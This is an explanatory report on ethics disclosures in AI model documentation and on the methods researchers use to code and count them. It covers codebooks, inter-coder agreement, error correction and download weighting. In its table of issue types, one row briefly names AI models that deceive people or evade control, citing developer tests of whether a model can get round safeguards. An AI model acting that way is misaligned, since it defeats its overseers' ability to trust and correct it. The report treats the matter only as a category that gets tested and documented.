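# Ethical considerations in the documentation of AI foundation models: how they are measured and what the measurements show

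## What AI model documentation is and what it was meant to record about ethics

When developers release an artificial intelligence (AI) model, they usually publish a written account of how they built it, what it is for and how it did in tests. Many also describe the harm it could do. These documents range from a few lines on a web page to well over a hundred pages. They give researchers in AI ethics a public record of the problems a developer considered before releasing the model.

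Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the page that accompanies an openly downloadable 2026 model, has a section headed "Misinformation and Misuse". It warns that people could use vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to produce falsehoods or harmful writing. The warning is an ethics disclosure, meaning any statement in a model's documentation about a possible harm, a moral or social drawback, a restriction of use or a mitigation. It would be just as true of any other vision-language model. Google DeepMind points to a toolkit for responsible use but doesn't estimate how likely the misuse is or whom it would hurt. Anyone comparing this disclosure with those for a thousand other models would have to decide whether a general warning should count for as much as a test result, and how to treat the same warning if another developer put it in a separate paper or under a different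 heading. Those decisions depend partly on what these documents are and what their inventors wanted them to include.

### The documents, their writers and their readers

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term *foundation model* in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a base for others to build on. California SB 53 (2025), a law on the most powerful models, defines the term similarly, as a model with a broad training dataset, general output and adaptability to many distinct tasks.

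They observe that a flaw in a foundation model passes to every model adapted from it. A warning about the base model therefore matters even to people who never use it directly. They also observe that the social effects of a model with countless possible uses are harder to foresee than those of a product with known users, which makes the model's documentation harder to write.

A *model card* is a structured document that a developer releases with a model to state its uses, test results, limits and ethical considerations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and intended each card to be one or two pages long. The people who built the model normally write the card. It was meant for engineers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy.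 Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, note a concern that such documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

A *system card* documents a whole AI system, because a product often runs on several models at once. Staff at Meta described the idea in 2022, and *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), repeats their example. The same kind of image classifier can help one system flag harmful content and another recommend posts, so a card for the classifier alone does not describe what either system does. Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, now use the name for a long document about a model as deployed, including its safeguards and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is about 145 pages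 long. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers provided some assessments. It also posts condensed summaries beside the full cards on its Transparency Hub (2026).

A *technical report* is a paper in which the developer explains, mainly to other researchers, how it built and tested a model. It is usually longer than a model card, but not necessarily more open. NTIA notes that in its GPT-4 report, OpenAI declined to say how large the model was, what hardware it used or how it constructed the dataset.

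In practice, the three types of documentation overlap. Google published the model card for PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, as an appendix to the technical report. Documents of the same type also differ in how much they disclose. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, while its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA concluded that such differences "frustrate meaningful comparison" between models and make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it.

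### The 2019 proposal and its ethics prompts

Mitchell and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, circulated their proposal for model cards in 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019, so it is usually dated 2019. They were reacting to a series of failures that had been discovered only after release. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that these systems made disproportionately more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Any documentation that came with models at the time gave buyers little help in spotting such problems beforehand.

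Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a card:

1. Model Details: who built the model, when, its version and type, its licence and a contact address.
2. Intended Use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may change how well the model works, such as skin type, camera or lighting.
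4. Metrics: the measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them.
5. Evaluation Data: the datasets behind the tests.
6. Training Data: the same for the data that shaped the model, as far as the developer can disclose it.
7. Quantitative Analyses: test results for each group separately, and for combinations such as older women.
8. Ethical Considerations.
9. Caveats and Recommendations: any concern that has not found a place elsewhere.

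Mitchell and colleagues suggested five prompts for the eighth section. Under *data*, the developer states whether the model uses sensitive data, such as data about legally protected characteristics. *Human life* covers decisions central to people's lives, such as those about health or safety, including unintended uses that someone could attempt. *Mitigations* are the steps the developer took during development to reduce risk. *Risks and harms* is the most demanding prompt, since the developer must work out who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Under *use cases*, the developer names any known applications that are especially fraught. Mitchell and colleagues also invited developers to mention review by an external board or testing with a particular community.

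"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says that ethical analysis often produces no precise solution, but that the process is worthwhile and can guide later work. It asks developers who cannot determine who might be harmed, or how badly, to note that the risks "were considered but remain unknown". The ethics section was therefore meant partly to record developers' reflection, including what they did not know.

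Letting developers write "unknown" is sensible, but it makes the entries harder to interpret for anyone who later counts them, because a developer could write it after a month of discussion or after ten seconds. A blank section is even more ambiguous. The developer may have found no risks, never looked for any, or preferred not to publish what it found. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. They wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted other checks as well, including third-party audits.

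The proposal also predates the term "foundation model". Its two worked examples were narrow tools, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. The developer of a smile detector can list its fraught uses in a line or two, but a list for a general language model could go on indefinitely. This may be one reason why warnings about such models tend to be as general as the Gemma 4 sentence.

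### Ethical content under other headings

Even in those two example cards, much of the ethical content is outside the ethics section. The smile detector's "Ethical Considerations" entry records only that the faces belong to celebrities and that the developers inferred no new information about them. The warning that the model is not suitable for detecting emotion appears under "Intended Use," and the warning that the evaluation does not capture race or skin type, a known source of unequal error, appears under "Caveats and Recommendations."

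The toxicity card also spreads ethical information across several sections. Its ethics section lists the values that guide the developers and explains that the model ignores a commenter's history to protect privacy. The restriction against fully automated moderation is under "Intended Use". The most serious finding is in the test results, which show that the model's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". This spread follows from the design, because "Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly called for separate results by group and treated that measurement as an ethical matter in itself.

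Current documents scatter the material further. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 card has a section called "Ethical Considerations and Risks", but it covers the removal of child sexual abuse material and some personal information under "Data Preprocessing". Safety tests have their own section, and the statement that gaps or biases in training data can limit the model's responses is under "Limitations". The contents list of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card has no ethics heading, although whole chapters concern possible harm. Its paragraph on the pay of the people who rate the model's answers is in the introduction, under "Crowd workers".

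A program that searched headings for the word "ethical" would find one section in the Gemma 4 card and nothing in the Anthropic card's table of contents. It would rank the Gemma card higher, even though it is the shorter document, for reasons that have little to do with how much attention either company paid to harm. Proposed reforms could make such a search even less reliable. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord want to keep the five prompts but rename their section "risk environment and risk management", and to add a section called "trustworthiness" for qualities such as privacy and fairness.

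### How Hugging Face made the card a default

Hugging Face runs a widely used site for sharing AI models. Each model has a repository, or folder of files, and the site displays the folder's README text file as the model's card. According to *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's instructions for uploaders, a card should describe intended uses and limitations, "including biases and ethical considerations". The top of the file holds metadata, short machine-readable labels for details such as language and licence, which the site uses in its search filters.

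Hugging Face thus spread the term "model card" faster than the practice of writing one. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) observe in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that the site labels any README a "Model Card", since it does not check the file's content or structure at publication. Many software libraries also add metadata automatically during an upload, so a card can exist before anyone has written any text for it. Hugging Face tells learners in *Building a model card*, a lesson in its online course, that cards are not required. The lesson suggests seven sections and explains all of them except "Limitations and bias".

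A fuller template arrived with Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022), in *Model Card Guidebook*, written at Hugging Face with the first author of the original proposal among its three authors. By then cards had already reached large language models, and Ozoani and colleagues list examples for GPT-2, GPT-3, BLOOM and OPT-175B. The current version, Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, has no heading called "Ethical Considerations". The material goes mainly into four places:

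- "Out-of-Scope Use", for foreseeable misuse and what users ought not to do.
- "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Here a bias is a stereotype or a gap in performance between groups, a risk is a socially relevant problem that the model might cause, and a limitation is a likely technical failure.
- "Societal Impact Assessment", an optional section on tests for matters such as child safety, privacy and violence.
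- "Environmental Impact", for the hardware, the hours of computing, the region and the carbon emitted.

Hugging Face recommends that three roles share the work of writing a model card. The developer writes the technical parts, and the project organizer writes the overview. The company considers a third role, the "sociotechnic", necessary for the parts on bias and risks. This is someone who can analyse how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist. One person may fill all three roles, and a lone uploader presumably has to. Later surveys found that uploaders leave many templates unfilled.

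Besides foundation models, the site hosts fine-tuned versions (trained further for a task), quantised versions (compressed to run on smaller machines) and merges of several existing models. Each can have its own card, so a count over the whole site includes them all.

### The kinds of ethical issue

The issues below recur in model documentation, though developers name and group them differently. The examples come from the cards and templates already described.

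| Issue | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model treats some groups worse than others | The toxicity classifier's poor results on comments containing "gay" or "lesbian" (Mitchell and colleagues) |
| Unequal service | The model works less well for some users | Output quality that varies by language (Anthropic) |
| Privacy | Personal information enters the model or comes out of it | Filtering of certain personal information from training data (Google DeepMind) |
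| Consent over data | People did not agree to the use of their work or websites | A web crawler that follows site owners' instructions on access (Anthropic) |
| False information | The model states things that are wrong | A warning about incorrect or outdated factual statements (Google DeepMind) |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Answers endanger children or people in distress | Tests of conversations about suicide and self-harm (Anthropic) |
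| Unsuitable use | Someone relies on the model where its errors are costly | The restriction against fully automated moderation (Mitchell and colleagues) |
| Misuse | Someone uses the model to do harm on purpose | Tests of whether the model will run covert influence campaigns (Anthropic) |
| Dangerous capability | The model could help to cause mass casualties | Tests on tasks relevant to biological weapons (Anthropic) |
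| Misbehaviour by the model | The model deceives people or evades control | Tests of whether it can get round safeguards (Anthropic) |
| Labour | People who label data or test models work for poor pay or in bad conditions | A commitment to use only platforms that share its belief in fair pay (Anthropic) |
| Environmental cost | Training and running the model uses energy | Fields for computing hours and carbon emitted (Hugging Face) |
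| Model welfare | The model itself might have interests that count morally | An assessment of the model's apparent attitude to its circumstances (Anthropic) |

Several of these have no obvious place among the five prompts of 2019, which mostly concern the data in a model and the consequences of using it. The prompts largely omit the labor and resources that go into making the model. Mitchell and colleagues did want developers to disclose what they paid annotators, the people who label data, but in the dataset's documentation. They had no prompt for energy. A researcher who used the 2019 ethics section as a complete list of issues would have nowhere to record Anthropic's paragraph on crowd workers or a carbon emissions figure in a Hugging Face card.

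## How ethical statements are turned into comparable data

Researchers who compare ethics disclosures across many models use content analysis, a method from the social sciences. They sort passages or whole documents into categories, or score them, and then count the results. They call the sorting *coding* and the written rules for it the *codebook*. Two teams can code the same model cards correctly and still report quite different percentages because their codebooks differ.

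### Choosing the models and the documents

The share of AI models that disclose an ethical risk depends heavily on which models a study includes. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) started with the 2,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2023, of which 1,869 had model cards. They added projects from GitHub, a site for sharing software, that contained or mentioned a model card. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) included only foundation models, and found 186 releases by collecting names from transparency indices, leaderboards and reports on AI developers. Percentages from the Hugging Face sample describe popular open models, including small and derived ones, while those from the second study describe foundation models prominent enough to appear in these sources, a bias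 that Reuel and colleagues acknowledge.

Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference in documentation quality between the most popular Hugging Face models in their sample and less popular ones. Model cards from companies and from GitHub contained more of the content recommended in the 2019 proposal than cards on Hugging Face did. This evidence is now several years old, but it suggests that where a sample comes from matters more than a popularity cut-off.

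Filtering documents by keyword can also change what a percentage means. Gao and colleagues kept only documents containing words from a list of ethics terms, then analysed the 265 that remained after further screening. Percentages of those documents can show what developers discuss when they write about ethics, but not how many developers write about it.

Researchers next choose the documentation scope, the set of documents that coders read for each model. Reuel and colleagues searched developers' websites for technical reports, model and system cards, blog posts and press releases, and treated everything from one launch as a single source. Gao and colleagues read model cards and README files. A bias test that a developer described only in a separate paper would therefore count in Reuel and colleagues' study but not in Gao and colleagues' study.

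Documents also change after publication. Reuel and colleagues used the latest version available, assuming that newer versions contain more. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied a different kind of document, the safety frameworks in which frontier developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text without marking the change, keeping the same web address or version label. Zhu stored a copy of every file with a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any alteration. If a study records only links, later readers can't be sure they are checking it against the text its coders read.

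### Units and categories

Coders then need a unit, the thing that receives a code. A card might have ten paragraphs on bias and one on privacy. It counts once as a card that mentions ethics if the unit is the document, but eleven times if the unit is the passage, with ten of those for bias. Coders can also code each pair of model and issue, which gives this card one code for bias, one for privacy and one for every issue it leaves out. Reuel and colleagues did this for 186 releases and seven issues, which gives 1,302 scores.

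Reuel and colleagues also had to decide what counts as one model. They treated sizes that came out together, such as those of Meta's Llama 3, as one release. Otherwise a developer that published one document about three sizes of a model could appear three times in the data. They counted later versions separately if those had their own documentation.

The choice of unit can change a headline result even when the coding stays the same. Zhu's unit was the individual commitment, such as a promise to test for a certain capability. Zhu found that developers had failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes to these commitments, such as changes to their scope or strength, in their own accounts of each revision. When Zhu grouped the same changes by section of the document, the figure fell to 49%, because a section counted as announced if the developer had announced any one change in it.

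Researchers can take their categories from theory or develop them from the documents they study. Reuel and colleagues used an existing taxonomy: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who prepare data or moderate content. Gao and colleagues read the documents first and grouped what they found into six themes, including risky model behaviour, ways to reduce risk, and suitable or unsuitable uses.

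Whether researchers use a fixed list of categories or draw themes from the texts determines whether a study can detect an omission. Labour stayed on Reuel and colleagues' fixed list even though 171 of the 186 releases earned no score in it. Themes drawn from the texts can't include a subject nobody wrote about. But a fixed list can leave out subjects that the texts do cover. Model welfare, which Anthropic now assesses in its system cards, fits none of the list's seven categories. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025), a study of dataset documentation, combined the approaches by starting with categories from theory and adding new ones whenever an item didn't clearly fit.

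Even with good categories, coders need rules for sentences that are hard to classify. Zhu's codebook treats a list that follows "including" as part of a commitment, so dropping an item is a material change, but treats a list that follows "for example" as illustrative. The first round of coding raised six questions that the codebook had not settled, and Zhu answered them in a second version. Gao and colleagues had four authors code ten documents separately and discuss their differences before one of them coded the rest. The other three could catch some of that author's habits, but only in passages the group discussed.

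### One disclosure under three kinds of code

Suppose that a model card contains this invented disclosure:

> The model may link some occupations to one gender, and it chose the stereotyped answer on 61% of items in a public bias benchmark. It should not be used to screen job applicants.

A yes/no code for bias records whether a model's documentation mentions bias. Such codes are quick to apply and work well for measuring coverage, the share of models whose documentation mentions a given issue. But a model card that says only "this model may be biased" gets the same yes as one that discusses bias in detail.

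A thematic code records what kind of statement the developer made. A coder might label the first sentence of this card "behavioural risk" and the second "use restriction". These labels would distinguish the card from one that described the problem without giving advice, but they would not show that the developer had run a test.

A depth score is meant to measure that difference. On Reuel and colleagues' scale, 0 means no mention or only a generic reference, and 1 means a vague mention, such as saying that the developer checks for a problem. A score of 2 requires concrete information about methods or results. A score of 3 requires the developer to explain the test well enough for a reader to understand or repeat it, and to put the result in context. The invented disclosure scores 2 for bias, but would score 1 without the 61%. To reach 3, the developer would have to name the benchmark, explain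 how it ran the test and discuss what the figure leaves out.

The second sentence adds nothing to the score because the scale rates only evaluations, and this sentence states a restriction on use. A company looking for hiring software might still find it the most useful sentence on the card. Readers therefore need to know what kind of depth a scale measures.

The steps also mean different things for different issues. For environmental and financial costs, Reuel and colleagues gave a 1 to technical details, such as chip type or running time, from which an outsider could estimate the cost. A 2 also does not represent twice the depth of a 1. The average scores they publish treat the steps as equal, but their regression analysis uses only the order of the scores.

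### TEDI's checkable questions

Much disagreement between coders comes from vague questions. Hutiri and colleagues tried to remove this vagueness with the Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators (TEDI), a set of 143 indicators for dataset documentation, each worded as a question about the text. For example, a coder can answer "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" by looking for a sentence that says so, without needing a theory of ethics to judge whether the dataset is ethical.

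Each question has four possible answers: not applicable, no, yes, and yes with evidence or justification. If the document mentions that consent was voluntary, the answer is yes. If it also reproduces the message that participants received, the answer is yes with evidence. Labour, often a catch-all category elsewhere, is divided into specific questions, such as whether workers were paid for training time, whether they paid fees to withdraw their earnings, and whether they could appeal unfair decisions.

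Hutiri and colleagues applied the framework to 114 datasets that include human voices. They marked a category "yes" if the documentation satisfied any question in it, rather than answering all 143 questions for each dataset. Consent has nine questions, so a single passing mention was enough for a yes. Any mention of a licence earned a yes for ownership, licensing and attribution. They describe the result as the most optimistic view of the documentation. A project can have detailed indicators and still report coarse figures, so readers have to check whether a percentage is based on individual questions or whole categories.

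### Measuring agreement between coders

To find out whether a codebook works, researchers have two people code the same documents independently and compare the results. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of documents that both coded alike. It can be misleading, since two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

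A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives two invented cases in which two coders each read 100 documents and record whether an issue appears.

| | Common issue | Rare issue |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 24 | 2 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 6 | 3 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 6 | 3 |
| Neither says yes | 64 | 92 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.94 |
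| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.37 |

For the common issue, each coder says yes to 30 of the 100 documents. If they assigned those answers at random, they would both say yes to about 9 documents (0.30 × 0.30) and both say no to about 49 (0.70 × 0.70), so chance agreement is 0.58. They agree on 88 documents, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.71. For the rare issue, each coder says yes to only 5 documents, which raises chance agreement to 0.905. They agree on 94 documents, so kappa is 0.37.

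People disagree about how high kappa should be. Gao and colleagues called a value of 0.61 "substantial" for the agreement between two of them on which words belonged on their keyword list. McHugh's stricter bands, set out in the medical paper *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, class 0.60 to 0.79 as moderate and 0.21 to 0.39 as minimal.

Researchers also disagree about whether kappa is fair to rare categories. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases, but kappa is slightly below zero because nearly every case falls in one category. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* repeats the objection that kappa assumes raters are always guessing, and so gives them no credit for recognising that most cases are alike. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend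 the B-statistic instead. It comes to 0.81 and 0.94 for the two invented cases, reversing the order so that the coding of the rare issue looks better.

Whether that is reassuring depends on what the study is for. The coders agreed almost perfectly on which documents do not mention the rare issue, but of the eight documents that at least one coder marked as mentioning it, they agreed on only two. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* recommends looking separately at agreement on positive cases when a trait is rare, since agreement on negatives otherwise dominates. By that measure, the coders agreed on 80% of their yes answers for the common issue and 40% for the rare one. For a study of what developers disclose, the 40% is the figure to worry about. Publishing all four counts would let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

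Labour is hard to code reliably for this reason and for practical ones. Coders see few examples, so they get little practice and the codebook has few real cases to draw on. The statements they see also tend to be ambiguous. Anthropic's commitment to use platforms that share its belief in fair pay could count as a labour disclosure, a vague mention or a statement of values, and a codebook written with bias tests in mind may have no rule for deciding which. When only five documents in a hundred mention an issue, disagreements over a few such sentences can greatly reduce agreement between coders.

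A high overall agreement score can hide disagreement on individual issues. Reuel and colleagues used 16 volunteer coders and, for the release documents, had a random 20 of the 186 releases coded twice. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows the pairs of coders to change and treats a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. Alpha was 0.75, above the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for tentative conclusions. But this figure pools all seven issues, and only 15 releases scored anything for labour, so a random 20 would typically include one or two of them. The 0.75 is therefore very weak evidence of how well coders agreed on labour.

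### When repeated runs of a language model agree

Language models can now do much of this coding, and running the same model several times costs little. However, agreement between the runs doesn't show that the codes are right, as Zhu's reliability checks illustrate in detail.

Most of the 710 rows in Zhu's data traced one commitment from one version of a framework to the next. For each material change, the coder decided whether the developer had announced it, partially announced it or been silent about it in its account of the revision. "Partially" meant that the developer named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 rows individually and changed 56 of the announcement codes. The same model then coded all 710 rows three more times without seeing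 the earlier codes.

On announcement status, the three runs agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.86. They agreed with Zhu's codes at only 0.69 to 0.71, mainly because the model used "partially announced" far more often than Zhu had. The 0.86 measures consistency and is not strong evidence that the model's codes are correct, since several runs of one model are likely to repeat the same misreading.

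Zhu went back over the 249 rows on which any run had disagreed, then had fresh instances of the model code those rows blind. Zhu ultimately changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partially announced. Agreement between the runs and Zhu's codes rose to between 0.84 and 0.85, and the share of material changes on which developers were entirely silent fell from 53% to 30%. Agreement among the runs was 0.86 with either set of codes, so it could not show which set was better.

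Even the 0.86 somewhat overstates agreement, because it includes rows where nothing material had changed and there was no real choice to make. On the rows that required a choice, the runs agreed at 0.76 to 0.80. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. On those that required a choice, they reached only 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's final codes, below Krippendorff's minimum. They agreed with each other at 0.79.

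Zhu was the only human who coded the material, and calls this the study's most consequential limitation. The later rise in agreement could have come from the model detecting partial announcements that Zhu had missed, or from Zhu drifting towards how the model applied a vague rule. Independent coding by a second person would have been better evidence than a fourth run.

### Correcting a count for known errors

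Human labels have another use. Once researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can correct its totals. They need its *sensitivity*, the share of real disclosures that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of documents without a disclosure that it correctly leaves alone. The correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

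true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The flagged documents include real disclosures that the classifier caught and other documents that it flagged by mistake. The observed share therefore equals sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share), and solving for the true share gives the correction formula.

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of model cards as containing a particular disclosure, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. Among 1,000 cards, about 176 would contain the disclosure. The classifier would correctly flag 159 of them and wrongly flag 41 of the other 824, for a total of 200.

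The correction is small here, but without it the same classifier would be nearly useless for a rare issue. If 1% of cards discussed labour, it would flag 5.85% of all cards, and most of those flags would be false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that raw counts from an imperfect language model are too high for uncommon things and too low for common ones. With these error rates, the change from too high to too low happens at a true share of one third.

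The formula can also give impossible answers. If the classifier flagged only 4% of cards, the corrected share would be −1.2%. Unless it arises by chance in a small sample, a negative share means the assumed error rates do not fit these documents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, which means the classifier is hardly better than guessing.

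Researchers usually have to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labelled, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. In an HIV testing example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty arose because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 that flags 30% of items, researchers need about 200 labelled examples to bring the confidence interval below ten percentage points.

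Those examples also have to resemble the documents in the main study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied the correction to a language model's judgements of whether pairs of items were similar. In a labelled set, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Applying those rates to 65,704 pairs assumes that the model errs equally often throughout, as the paper acknowledges. That assumption would be doubtful for a classifier tested on short Hugging Face cards and then used on Anthropic's 145-page system card.

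### Copies and downloads

Many developers copy their ethics text, so Gao and colleagues compared the ethics paragraphs of every pair of documents to find duplicates. Their method represents each text by its words, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, and measures how far apart two texts are. Many pairs had a distance of exactly zero. The researchers grouped texts that were within a small distance of each other and kept one at random from each group.

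Removing duplicate statements makes sense for a study of themes, because otherwise one popular template could look like a widespread concern. It makes less sense for a study of coverage, because someone who downloads a model with a copied warning still receives a warning. Copied text can also be informative. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a foundation model and repeats the original warning about gender stereotypes may be telling users what they need to know.

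Counting each document once also gives a model with ten users the same weight as one with ten million. That count shows what developers do, while weighting by downloads gives a better picture of what users are likely to encounter. Suppose one model has 900,000 downloads and a bias disclosure, and nine others have 100,000 downloads between them and no disclosure. The disclosure rate is 10% when each model counts once and 90% when models are weighted by downloads.

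Downloads only roughly measure how much a model is used. One company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while another user downloads it every day for automated tests. Models available only through a company's own service have no public download count, and Reuel and colleagues note that reliable figures on their use are hard to get. Weighting by downloads is therefore practical for open models but mostly impossible for closed frontier models.

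Weighting by popularity can also interfere with the error correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if a language model makes more mistakes on items that many people see, error rates from an unweighted sample will be wrong for a weighted count. Popular models may well have longer and more complicated documentation, so a classifier could easily make more mistakes on it.

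### Disclosure and conduct

Even if the coders agree and the corrected percentages are accurate, a disclosure score may still lack *construct validity*, meaning that it may not capture what people take it to measure. The score measures what a developer wrote. Hutiri and colleagues state that a "yes" in TEDI shows that the information is available, but doesn't confirm that the dataset meets the ethical standard in question. To determine whether it does, an auditor would have to examine the evidence and make a judgement.

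Scores that accurately measure disclosure can still rank developers in the wrong order as employers. A developer that paid its data workers well but published nothing about it would score 0 for labour, while one that paid them badly could score 3 if it published the wages, the hours and the method behind the figures.

Reuel and colleagues' scoring rules also give no credit for admitting that a test was not done. A developer that says it did not test for bias gets a 0, the same as one that never mentions the subject, while a developer that writes "We check for bias" and gives no details gets a 1. Reuel and colleagues came across no developer that admitted to not testing, so the rule changed none of their scores. But Mitchell and colleagues had asked for this kind of honesty when they invited developers to record that a risk remained unknown.

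If readers treat disclosures as a list of faults, a developer that publishes its test results can even look worse than one that doesn't. The invented card reports that the model chose the stereotyped answer 61% of the time. A competitor's model might do so 80% of the time, but if the competitor has never published a test, nobody has a bad number to quote. To find out which model is worse, someone outside both companies would have to give both models the same test.

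## What researchers find when they read the documents by hand

The ethics statements researchers find in model documentation are mostly warnings about how a model might behave and limits on how people should use it. Fewer statements describe what the developer did about a problem, and many of the warnings are too general to act on. These findings hold across studies with different samples and codebooks. Estimates of how many developers write about ethics at all vary widely, largely because researchers read different documents and counted different things.

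### What 265 documents discuss

Gao and colleagues began with 2,347 documents, most of them model cards from Hugging Face and the rest from GitHub. The documents covered popular open models of every size, not only foundation models. The researchers built a keyword filter by extending a seed list of ethics-related words. Two of them judged the 205 candidate words and disagreed about a fair number. Those disagreements matter because nobody read a document that contained no word on the final list. The filter could have excluded a card that advised against using a model to diagnose patients if its author wrote in plain medical language.

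The filter also picked up text that had nothing to do with ethics, because words that suggest ethics can have technical meanings. "Bias", for example, is also the name of a constant that a neural network adds in its calculations. These false matches were more common in some sources than in others, and the researchers had to remove them.

After they also removed near-identical texts, 265 documents remained, or 11% of the original set. That figure is best read as a minimum for the share that discussed ethics, because it excludes copied texts and any documents the keyword filter missed.

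Gao and colleagues sorted the statements in the 265 documents into 81 codes and grouped the codes into six themes. A document could contain several themes. Risky model behaviour and suitable or unsuitable uses each appeared in 49% of the documents, ways to reduce risk in 43%, and data quality in 28%.

These are shares of documents already known to mention ethics, so the 49% doesn't mean that half of all open models come with a warning about risky behaviour.

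Environmental impact appeared in under 6% of the documents. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), which drew on the same results, reports that 15 cards gave a carbon footprint. The number in the original set could be higher, because a card with a carbon figure but no other ethical content would have passed the filter only if the keyword list included an environmental term.

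### How specific the statements are

About 38% of the mentions of bias in the 265 documents didn't name a group that the model might treat unfairly. A hospital that reads only that a model "may be biased" doesn't know whether to test it on older patients or on people who speak a second language. The 2019 proposal recommended that developers say who might be harmed.

Much of the advice to downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model, was also generic. Puhlfürß and colleagues found similar advice in the cards they read. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model, recommends that users fine-tune it for their own purpose, and another suggests that users do further risk assessments. Both recommendations are sound for almost any model, so users learn little from them about the one they downloaded.

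Bhat and colleagues describe a model card on Salesforce's website whose ethics section reads "we attempted to avoid bias and other ethical risks" by leaving demographic data out of the model. The card doesn't explain which data counted as demographic or whether anyone tested the result. Leaving such data out doesn't guarantee fairness, because other details, such as a postcode, can reveal much the same information.

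The second example, which they praise, is also a Salesforce card, for the text generator CTRL. The company had CTRL "evaluated internally as well as externally by third parties" before release, and one of the outside evaluators was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The card also describes in detail what the company did to reduce misuse.

The same difference appears in statements about a model's limits, where vagueness can do as much harm as in an ethics section. One Hugging Face card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which doesn't tell users whether it works on social media posts as well as news articles. According to Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which detects people, bags and faces in images, the model may fail when a target is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, when more than 20% of it is hidden, or when the light is poor. Someone choosing a model for a dim car park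 could use that warning, even though it contains no ethical vocabulary.

### Company, GitHub and Hugging Face cards in 2022

Bhat and colleagues read their documents in 2022, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. They wanted to grade how well each document covered a topic, but their coders could not agree on grades, so they switched to 22 yes/no questions about whether a document covered a topic at all. In a test on 15 documents, the coders' agreement reached a kappa of 0.59. They disagreed most on the questions about the training data and the kind of input a model was meant to handle. After the team clarified those questions, the kappa for them rose to 0.73, and one author rated all 132 documents.

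About 35% of the documents contained some discussion of bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% described how the developer had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% included measurements to support their statements about one. Only 32% included guidance on when not to use the model.

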